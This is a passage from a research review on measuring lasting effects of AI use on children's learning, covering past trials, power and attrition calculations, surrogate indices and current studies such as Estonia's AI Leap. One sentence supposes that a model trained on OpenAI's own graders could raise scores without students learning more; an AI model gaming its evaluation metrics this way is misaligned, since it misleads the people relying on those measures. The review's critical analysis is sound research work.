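Effects in these trials shrank most over the first two years, so a study of AI should keep testing children for at least two years after the AI use stops. A few weeks of follow-up would probably overstate how long the effect lasts.

### Laptops in Peru

The longest randomized follow-up of a classroom technology comes from the One Laptop per Child programme, which gave children cheap laptops designed for learning. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 rural primary schools in Peru for ten years. The government had randomly chosen 296 of them to receive a laptop for every pupil, starting in 2009.

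The researchers followed the schools and the pupils separately. For the schools, they compared the national exam results of each new group of second-graders until 2016 to see whether teachers got better at using the laptops. They found no improvement, and could rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools.

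Researchers studying Peru's One Laptop per Child program matched pupils to later exam and enrolment records to look for lasting effects. They found no significant effects on exam scores in secondary school, finishing primary or secondary school, or enrolling in university. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a 2026 summary, reports that pupils in the program were about 2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

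In 2013 the researchers also surveyed 140 of the schools, chosen at random, and gave pupils a matrix test of reasoning. After four years the laptops had made pupils much better at using that kind of laptop (0.40 SD) but had no clear effect on their reasoning.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and no internet access, and teachers in the laptop schools reported using computers in class less than one hour more per week than other teachers did. The laptops were unlikely to change how pupils reason, because pupils hardly used them for schoolwork and the laptops could not do the work for them.

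The study is more useful as a model of how to run a long follow-up. Cueto's team used the education ministry's existing records of exams and enrolment, so they did not have to find and test thousands of teenagers. But they could use only the exams the ministry chose to hold, and the share of schools giving the second-grade exam fell to 39 percent by 2016.

The comparison group also nearly disappeared. An earlier study had evaluated 320 other schools from the same lottery for 15 months. The government then gave laptops to that study's comparison schools, so the ten-year study had to leave out all 320. The ten-year study's 2024 working paper reports that even the remaining comparison schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019. Researchers planning a long AI trial need an agreement from the start on how long the comparison schools will wait for access.

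### Adaptive software in India

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, studied Mindspark, a program that adjusts mathematics and Hindi lessons to each pupil's level. They paired 80 government schools in Rajasthan and randomly chose one school in each pair to replace some ordinary lessons with Mindspark sessions in a computer lab. About 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8 took part each year. Independent testers tested all of them on a common scale.

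| Time since the start | Mathematics | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 5 months | +0.15 SD | +0.11 SD |
| 18 months | +0.22 SD | +0.20 SD |
| About 30 months | +0.24 SD | +0.21 SD |

The gains almost stopped growing after 18 months, although pupils were still learning from Mindspark. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the third year alone added about 0.10 SD in mathematics, and that pupils keep only 60 to 70 percent of a gain from one year to the next. At 65 percent, the earlier gain of 0.22 SD shrinks to 0.14, and the new 0.10 raises it to 0.24. They warn against estimating a long programme's effect by adding up its yearly effects.

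Pupils were still using Mindspark at every test, so the study shows how gains accumulate but not how much of them remains after a programme ends. The researchers had planned a longer follow-up but dropped it when the pandemic closed schools for about 18 months. The closures affected both groups, so they would not have biased the comparison, but they made any later result hard to interpret.

The choice of test also mattered. A study that relied on the schools' own exams would have missed the gains, because Mindspark had no significant effect on those exams in grades 5 and 8. Most pupils were years behind the curriculum, and over 97 percent of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave to eighth-graders were below their grade level.

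### Working out the number of schools

Researchers choose a trial's size by calculating the smallest effect it could reliably detect. By convention this means an effect that would come out statistically significant in 80 percent of such trials, which is called 80 percent power. When half the schools go to each condition, the formula is:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √( [ρ(1 − R²) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²) / n] × 4 / J )

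Here J is the number of schools, n is the number of pupils tested in each, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. R² is the share of variation that baseline tests explain, assumed to be the same between and within schools. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80 percent power.

With 100 schools of 100 pupils each, ρ = 0.15 and R² = 0.6, the first term in the square brackets is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 and the second is 0.85 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0034. Their sum is 0.0634, and multiplying it by 4/100 gives 0.0025. The square root of that is 0.05, and multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.14 SD.

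The first term is much larger than the second and doesn't depend on the number of pupils. Testing 200 pupils in each school instead of 100 would barely change the result, so researchers should spend extra money on more schools. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 education trials. A study with 100 schools would probably miss an effect of that size, and detecting it would take about 200 schools.

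Nobody has measured how much AI use slows a child's cognitive growth, but suppose, for illustration, that it reduces growth by 0.03 SD a year. A one-year trial would need about 2,200 schools and 220,000 pupils to detect that. If the losses added up fully, the gap after five years would be 0.15 SD, which a trial with 100 schools could just detect. Running a trial for longer can therefore greatly reduce the number of schools it needs. Strömberg and colleagues found that losses on Chinese entrance exams were largest for students who had used AI for two years or more, which also favours long studies.

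But the Indian results suggest that losses may not add up fully. The table compares full carry-over with 65 percent carry-over a year.

| Years of AI use | Gap if losses add up | Schools needed | Gap with 65% carry-over | Schools needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 SD | 2,200 | 0.03 SD | 2,200 |
| 2 | 0.06 SD | 550 | 0.05 SD | 810 |
| 3 | 0.09 SD | 250 | 0.06 SD | 510 |
| 5 | 0.15 SD | 90 | 0.08 SD | 350 |

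With 65 percent carry-over, the gap never exceeds about 0.09 SD, so a 100-school trial would probably not detect it after five years or even ten.

Two other problems increase the number of schools needed. Baseline tests predict scores less well as the years pass. If R² falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over five years, a study of 100 schools can detect only gaps of 0.17 SD or more, and detecting the 0.15 SD gap would take about 130 schools. The table also assumes that comparison children don't use AI, and any use among them shrinks the gap further.

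Measuring effects after children stop using AI is even harder, because the remaining gap may be small. If the losses add up to 0.15 SD after five years and half of that gap closes in the next year, researchers need about 350 schools to detect the remaining 0.075 SD. A trial just large enough to detect the original loss is too small to show whether it later shrank or disappeared, so researchers should base the number of schools on the effect they expect to remain.

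### Children who drop out

Losing pupils at random reduces a trial's precision only slightly. If half the pupils in every school left, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.141 to 0.145 SD. Losing whole schools reduces precision more. If 20 of the 100 schools withdrew, the smallest detectable effect would rise to 0.16 SD, and the five-year gap of 0.15 SD would be too small to detect reliably.

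Dropout can bias the result even when both groups lose the same share of pupils, if different kinds of pupils leave each group. Suppose AI use has lowered scores by 0.15 SD after five years, and 30 percent of pupils have left each group. In the comparison group, the leavers are typical pupils. In the AI group, struggling pupils were more likely to leave, so the leavers score 0.35 SD below the average of everyone who started in that group. The 70 percent who stayed then score 0.35 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.15 SD above that average, so the measured effect is zero.

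Researchers often report equal dropout rates as a sign that a trial is sound, but they also need to compare the baseline scores of the pupils who left each group. This comparison can still miss dropouts whose scores fell only after the baseline test.

Losses of this size are normal in long studies. Cueto and colleagues could match 69 percent of second-graders to fourth-grade exam results and 48 percent to eighth-grade exam results. Barcaui lost 29 percent of his adult students in 45 days. Children who start a study at 11 will also change schools, so researchers should keep comparing them by the school where they started.

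The best remedy is to find and test the missing children. In their final round, Muralidharan and Singh sent testers to the homes of pupils who had missed the school test. Where that costs too much, researchers can pick one in five of the missing children at random, make every effort to test them, and count each result five times. They can also show how the conclusion would change if all the missing AI users had scored, say, 0.35 SD below average.

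### Predicting the late result from early ones

A six-year study risks producing outdated results when the technology changes every few months. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on a graduate admissions test, but it measured only immediate learning. The paper notes that AI tutors can go out of date before researchers publish a long study of them.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from economics for predicting long-run effects from early results. It combines several early outcomes, called surrogates, into one prediction of the late outcome. Doctors do something similar when they use tumour size to predict survival.

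Researchers first use an older dataset that records early and late outcomes for the same people to estimate how the early outcomes predict the late one. They then apply the estimated formula to each child in the new trial and compare the two groups' predictions. Suppose that in the older dataset, an extra SD of reasoning at 12 predicted 0.5 SD more reasoning at 17, and an extra SD of persistence at 12 predicted 0.2 SD more. If AI use lowers reasoning at 12 by 0.10 SD and persistence by 0.15 SD, the predicted loss in reasoning at 17 is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 SD.

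In the 2019 version of the paper, the economists tested this on a job-training experiment in California. They used employment in the first six quarters to predict the programme's effect over nine years, and the standard errors were 35 percent smaller than those from measuring the nine-year outcome directly. The experiment would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to get the same precision from direct measurement.

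*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the treatment is unconfounded in the new trial, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. The third, comparability, is that early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in the old data and the new trial.

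AI use could easily violate surrogacy. A 12-year-old might reason as well as her classmates but already have the habit of handing any difficult task to AI. If the study tests only her reasoning, the prediction will show no harm, but the damage will appear at 15, when the work gets harder.

Comparability is an even bigger problem, because all the older data come from children who grew up without chatbots. Good homework used to be a sign of learning, so it helped predict later exam results. Since ChatGPT, that link has weakened or reversed. Rismanchian and colleagues found that scores on word problems, relative to graph problems, rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. A prediction based on the unsupervised scores would have shown a gain when there was a loss.

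Using only supervised, unassisted tests as surrogates avoids that mistake, but the link between these scores and later ability can still change. Good readers at 12 may have become good reasoners at 17 partly because they wrote hundreds of essays in between. If chatbots write the essays instead, the same reading score may predict later reasoning less well.

Research on fadeout suggests that a surrogate index for AI could also exaggerate how much of an early loss will last. Children's test scores are strongly correlated from year to year, partly because their families and schools stay the same. Hart and colleagues note that the effects of programmes often fade much faster than these correlations suggest, and in their data, early effects on skills were only loosely related to effects in adulthood.

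*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a method that relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions by learning the link between short-term and long-term effects from many past experiments instead of from individual children. The method needs at least as many experiments as there are early measurement dates, and usually far more, but research on children and AI does not yet have one trial with a long-term result.

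For now, a surrogate index is best used as a forecast that researchers can check. A team could test children at 12, register its prediction for age 17, and still test them at 17. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* takes a similar approach in development economics, checking the method against nine randomized trials. If the team's prediction was accurate, researchers could end later studies of newer chatbots at age 12 with more confidence.

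## Which studies exist or are under way, and what do they leave out?

Most studies are short, and most of their participants are over 18. Reviewers and funders have not yet reported any trial that is large enough to detect a slow loss in children's reasoning and long enough to show whether they recover. A few larger programmes have started or been announced since 2025.

### Counting the studies

The widest search for research on adolescents is SPARK, the Survey of Possibilities on AI Research and Knowledge. Hopelab, an American organisation that works on young people's mental health, commissioned it from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Annie Maheux, Kaitlyn Burnell, Anthony Vaccaro and their team looked for every peer-reviewed study of AI use, published from 2020 to 2025, whose participants had an average age between 10 and 20. They found 82. (One passage on Hopelab's website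 says 95, but the review's own summary gives 82.)

According to Hopelab, 60 to 70 percent of the studies focus on education, and fewer than 15 percent on companionship, social development or mental health. The number of studies of schoolchildren must be lower than 82, since the limit of an average age of 20 allows studies of undergraduates. At the start of 2026, no published study had combined data on adolescents' AI use with brain measurements or with outcomes recorded over time.

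The second half of that finding is already out of date, because the Chinese homework study appeared in June 2026 and covers 30 months of students' marks. However, that study measures school achievement rather than cognition and relies on remembered start dates for AI use. More work is coming. Of the 100 researchers and professionals in Hopelab's account of the SPARK survey, 52 were already studying young people and AI, and another 12 planned to start soon. One of them complained that the work is "already outdated and still under review".

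Other reviews describe similar shortages. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* cites 46 studies, of which 35 sampled university students and only 8 included anyone under 18. Four collected data more than once, and two were experiments. The review covers studies that bear on one theory of motivation, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking* found 22 studies, concentrated in East Asia, Southeast Asia and North America. They mostly measured children's experience of the tools and short-term results.

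Stanford SCALE's November 2026 review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, uses a stricter filter. Of 868 papers added to Stanford's repository for the review, 201 were randomized trials or used a design like a natural experiment. Only 32 of those met the standard for strong causal evidence. Including the papers from the earlier review, the total is 52, of which 42 concern tools for students. Most of the new student studies took place outside schools, mainly in colleges, and only five were in American schools.

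In the American studies where gains lasted, the follow-up test came three days to a week after the learning session. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains. Follow-ups this short can't rule out long-term losses either. The count may miss some good studies, because a language model did the first screening and the repository consists mainly of preprints.

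### Papers with serious problems

In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a study of 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI. The journal's publisher, the American Psychological Association, issued a press release, and *Time* covered the study. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that three researchers at the University of Bern then found chart bars that did not match their labels and results that appeared mathematically impossible. Other critics found a reference to a paper that does not exist.

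The author attributed the chart to a rendering error, supplied a different reference, and gave the journal proof of ethics approval. The journal was still investigating in June. Even if every number is right, the paper provides little evidence about thinking ability. Its title mentions executive function and cognitive harm, but the study measured people's confidence and their reliance on AI.

A journal has also retracted a meta-analysis of learning gains from AI. Problems in a meta-analysis can spread further than problems in a single study, because researchers tend to cite the pooled figure without checking the studies behind it. Even a meta-analysis done without mistakes can mislead if researchers publish mainly positive results, which may be happening in this new field, according to the review of creativity studies. That review did not include a formal assessment of bias in the studies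 it covered.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has the largest research programme on schoolchildren's use of AI. The programme, AI Leap, launched in 2025 and covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to Apolitical, an online network for public servants. The pilot year has a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners, including the telecoms company Telia.

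Students use the AI Leap app, which OpenAI built on ChatGPT with researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT will write it on request. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the app, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes. Teachers got AI tools in August 2025, but students had to wait until late January 2026, after a change in the law allowed schools to use AI applications in formal lessons.

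The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomized trial of the app's effects. They are collecting students' chat logs and standardized test results, and tracking changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI says the research involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 "over several months". Earlier trials in schools left out persistence, among other abilities, so the results will be useful even if the trial is too short to show a lasting effect. Apolitical reported that findings were due later in 2026, but no results on learning appear to have come out by early December.

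The published descriptions leave out what the comparison group receives. This is a serious gap, because every upper secondary school got access at the same time. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites an early 2024 survey in which 90 percent of upper secondary students had already used AI for learning. The trial can therefore show whether a guided app is better than the chatbots students already use, but not how growing up with AI affects them.

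Low take-up may make even that difference hard to detect. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which is about 19 percent of the 20,000. If weekly users gained 0.20 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average effect of access would be 0.19 × 0.20, or about 0.04 SD. If the researchers randomized whole schools, a trial of 154 schools could reliably detect only effects of about 0.11 SD or more, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for school trials. If they randomized individual students, a trial of 20,000 could detect effects of about 0.03 SD, but classmates in different groups could share the app.

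Take-up may have risen since March, but it probably still varies between schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes visits to five schools between February and April, with interviews of 22 students and 11 teachers. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account. Comparing schools by app use would therefore partly mean comparing how well organized they are.

AI Leap is expanding to vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year, as Eurydice, the European Commission's network on education systems, announced in *Estonia* (2025). The programme's head, Ivo Visak, says in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that he knows of no vocational school that has not asked to join. If all of them want to join, a lottery could decide which schools start a year or two later, and those schools would serve as a comparison group. Visak also says that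 pupils in basic school, which runs to grade 9, already use AI on a massive scale, so the next students to join the programme will arrive with years of unmeasured chatbot use.

### OpenAI as maker and measurer

The Estonian trial is also the main test of OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company announced in March 2026 and developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford. The suite has five parts:

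- instructions that change how the model teaches
- classifiers that find "learning moments" in students' conversations
- graders that score whether the student reached her goal in each of those moments and how well the interaction followed good teaching practice
- graders that track the same student's engagement, persistence and study strategies over time
- established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after they have access

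Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations. OpenAI plans to release the suite publicly after the validation studies.

OpenAI argues that a test score at the end of a short trial doesn't show how a student used AI, or whether using it improved recall but reduced persistence or motivation. This is a good argument for giving researchers usage logs. Questionnaires are poor substitutes, and asking young people to donate their chats has produced only small samples. In Estonia, researchers can analyse the logs of thousands of students.

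The problem is that OpenAI supplies the product, helped design the measures, and is helping run the trial. It also wants to use the suite to improve its models. If OpenAI trains a model to score well on the suite's graders, the scores may rise without students learning more.

The measures are also closely tied to the chatbot. OpenAI defines recall as how accurately a student remembers content from earlier interactions, and its graders assess persistence from the student's conversations. The measures therefore miss the persistence of a student who struggles with a problem on paper for an hour, and they will make a student look like a strong learner if she asks the app for hints but gets her essays from another company's chatbot. The established tests are a better guide to lasting effects, but only if someone makes sure that students take them without help.

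The university partners are only partly independent. Tartu helped build the app it is evaluating. Susanna Loeb, who directs the Stanford group, is quoted in OpenAI's announcement and is also an author of Stanford's review of the causal evidence. AI Leap has published an independent risk assessment of the programme, but it also comes from the University of Tartu, from its Centre for Ethics. These ties don't show that anyone is biased, but they do mean that outside researchers should be able to check the results, ideally with access to the anonymized data and to outcomes that the company does not control, such as national exam scores.

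### Cohorts

Unlike the Estonian programme, the ABCD Study has many years of data from before its participants used chatbots. It has followed nearly 12,000 young Americans for a decade with $500 million from the US National Institutes of Health, according to the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a research organisation. Participants took their first cognitive tests at ages 9 to 11, and the study also tracks their brains, behaviour and social development. To study the effects of AI use, researchers would have to compare heavier and lighter users with similar early scores.

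ABCD lacks a good record of AI use. SPARK found no published study linking adolescents' AI use to longitudinal or brain outcomes, so ABCD had not produced one by the start of 2026. Its phone logs cover only a small share of participants. Researchers could recover some of the missing information by asking participants to donate their ChatGPT histories, then compare years of AI use with test scores from before and after. But the participants were already teenagers when ChatGPT came out, so the study can't show what happens to a child who starts using AI at 8.

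Brookings asks whether studies like ABCD could track children's cognitive growth in relation to AI, or whether that would need a new consortium. In March 2026, AIR announced the AI Century Study, a new cohort study meant to follow American children and their families for 100 years. In October, AIR hired Gaya Dowling, who had directed ABCD from its start, to lead it.

The American Institutes for Research (AIR) is paying for *The AI Century Study* itself, though it expects other funders to join, and it promises that the study will not evaluate or promote any company's product. That makes the study more independent than the Estonian research. AIR plans to use surveys, interviews and administrative records, but it does not mention logs of AI use or supervised tests of what children can do alone. Without these, the study would have the main weaknesses of screen-time research. It has no published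 results, and each year before testing begins leaves fewer children whom researchers can test before they start using AI.

The Born in Bradford study has already surveyed teenagers about AI. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools. Nearly 88 percent lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods and 72 percent were of Pakistani heritage, groups that most studies miss. A quarter used AI daily, 39 percent did not trust its answers at all, and 47.5 percent never checked them.

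The last figure may overstate the share of AI users who never check. About 26.5 percent of the pupils never used AI, and if all of them ticked "never" for checking, only about 29 percent of the AI users never check.

The percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 1,443 pupils. In the youngest year group, 34.9 percent used AI daily, 25.6 percent weekly, 15.1 percent monthly and 2.3 percent yearly, while 22.1 percent never did. These percentages match 30, 22, 13, 2 and 19 pupils out of 86, although 432 pupils in that year took the survey. The same arithmetic gives totals of 265 and 245 pupils for the other two years, or about 600 in all. The finding that the youngest pupils are more likely than older ones to use AI daily is therefore based on about 30 daily users in the youngest group.

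This was a pilot questionnaire. The larger study is still running and has no results on cognition and AI yet, but it could show how pupils' habits at 13 relate to their schooling at 16 if the researchers keep asking the same questions and more pupils answer them.

### New trials

The English trials planned for 2027 are short, but one has an unusually good design. The Education Endowment Foundation is seeking up to 63 schools for a trial in which 14- and 15-year-olds revise science with a guided chatbot, with a standard chatbot, or without AI, then take an unaided test one or two weeks later. Comparing the three groups lets the researchers separate any harm done by a chatbot from any benefit added by guidance. The Turkish trial made the same comparison, but without the delay before the test.

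The second trial, in up to 51 schools, compares six weeks of mathematics homework using Gemini's guided mode with the usual homework support for 13- and 14-year-olds. Its researchers will have to find out how many pupils in the comparison group use a chatbot at home anyway. The third trial covers biology in up to 20 schools and also looks at pupils' judgment about when to use AI. All three trials pay particular attention to disadvantaged pupils.

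In the United States, the American Institutes for Research's *AIR Launches AI in Education Network* announces six studies of how schools use AI and how to increase its benefits. Studies of school tools are easier to fund and organize than studies of children using free chatbots on their own at home, but the latter are closer to what parents worry about.

### Where the evidence is missing

Children under 12 are almost absent from studies of lasting effects, although some of them already use AI. Researchers have tested whether six- and eight-year-olds prefer to ask ChatGPT or a parent, and have registered a trial of AI and creativity in Chinese primary schools. Neither study is designed to follow children for years.

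Research in poorer countries includes good randomized trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but these lasted six and eight weeks and tested supervised lessons. They cannot show what happens when children there use chatbots alone, perhaps with no qualified teacher to notice a problem.

The table compares the main programmes, along with two completed studies described earlier.

| Study | Children under 12 | Skepticism or independence | AI use at home | Follow-up beyond two years | Lower-income country |
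| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Leap trial, Estonia | No, ages 16 to 18 | Persistence and self-regulation | Only in the programme's app | No, several months | No |
| ABCD Study, US | Tested from age 9, before chatbots | No published link to AI use | Phone logs for a minority | Yes, ten years so far | No |
| AI Century Study, US | Planned | Not announced | Planned, through surveys | Planned | No |
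| Born in Bradford, England | No, ages 12 to 15 | Self-reported trust and checking | Self-reported, not separated from school use | Possible, study continues | No, but a deprived area |
| Three English trials, 2027 | No, ages 13 to 15 | One tests when pupils choose to use AI | Mathematics homework in one trial | No, about three weeks at most | No |
| Chinese homework study | No, grades 7 to 12 | No | Homework, from students' memories | 30 months of marks, with AI use continuing | Middle-income |
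| Gemini trial, Sierra Leone | No, junior secondary | No | No, used in lessons | No, eight weeks | Yes |
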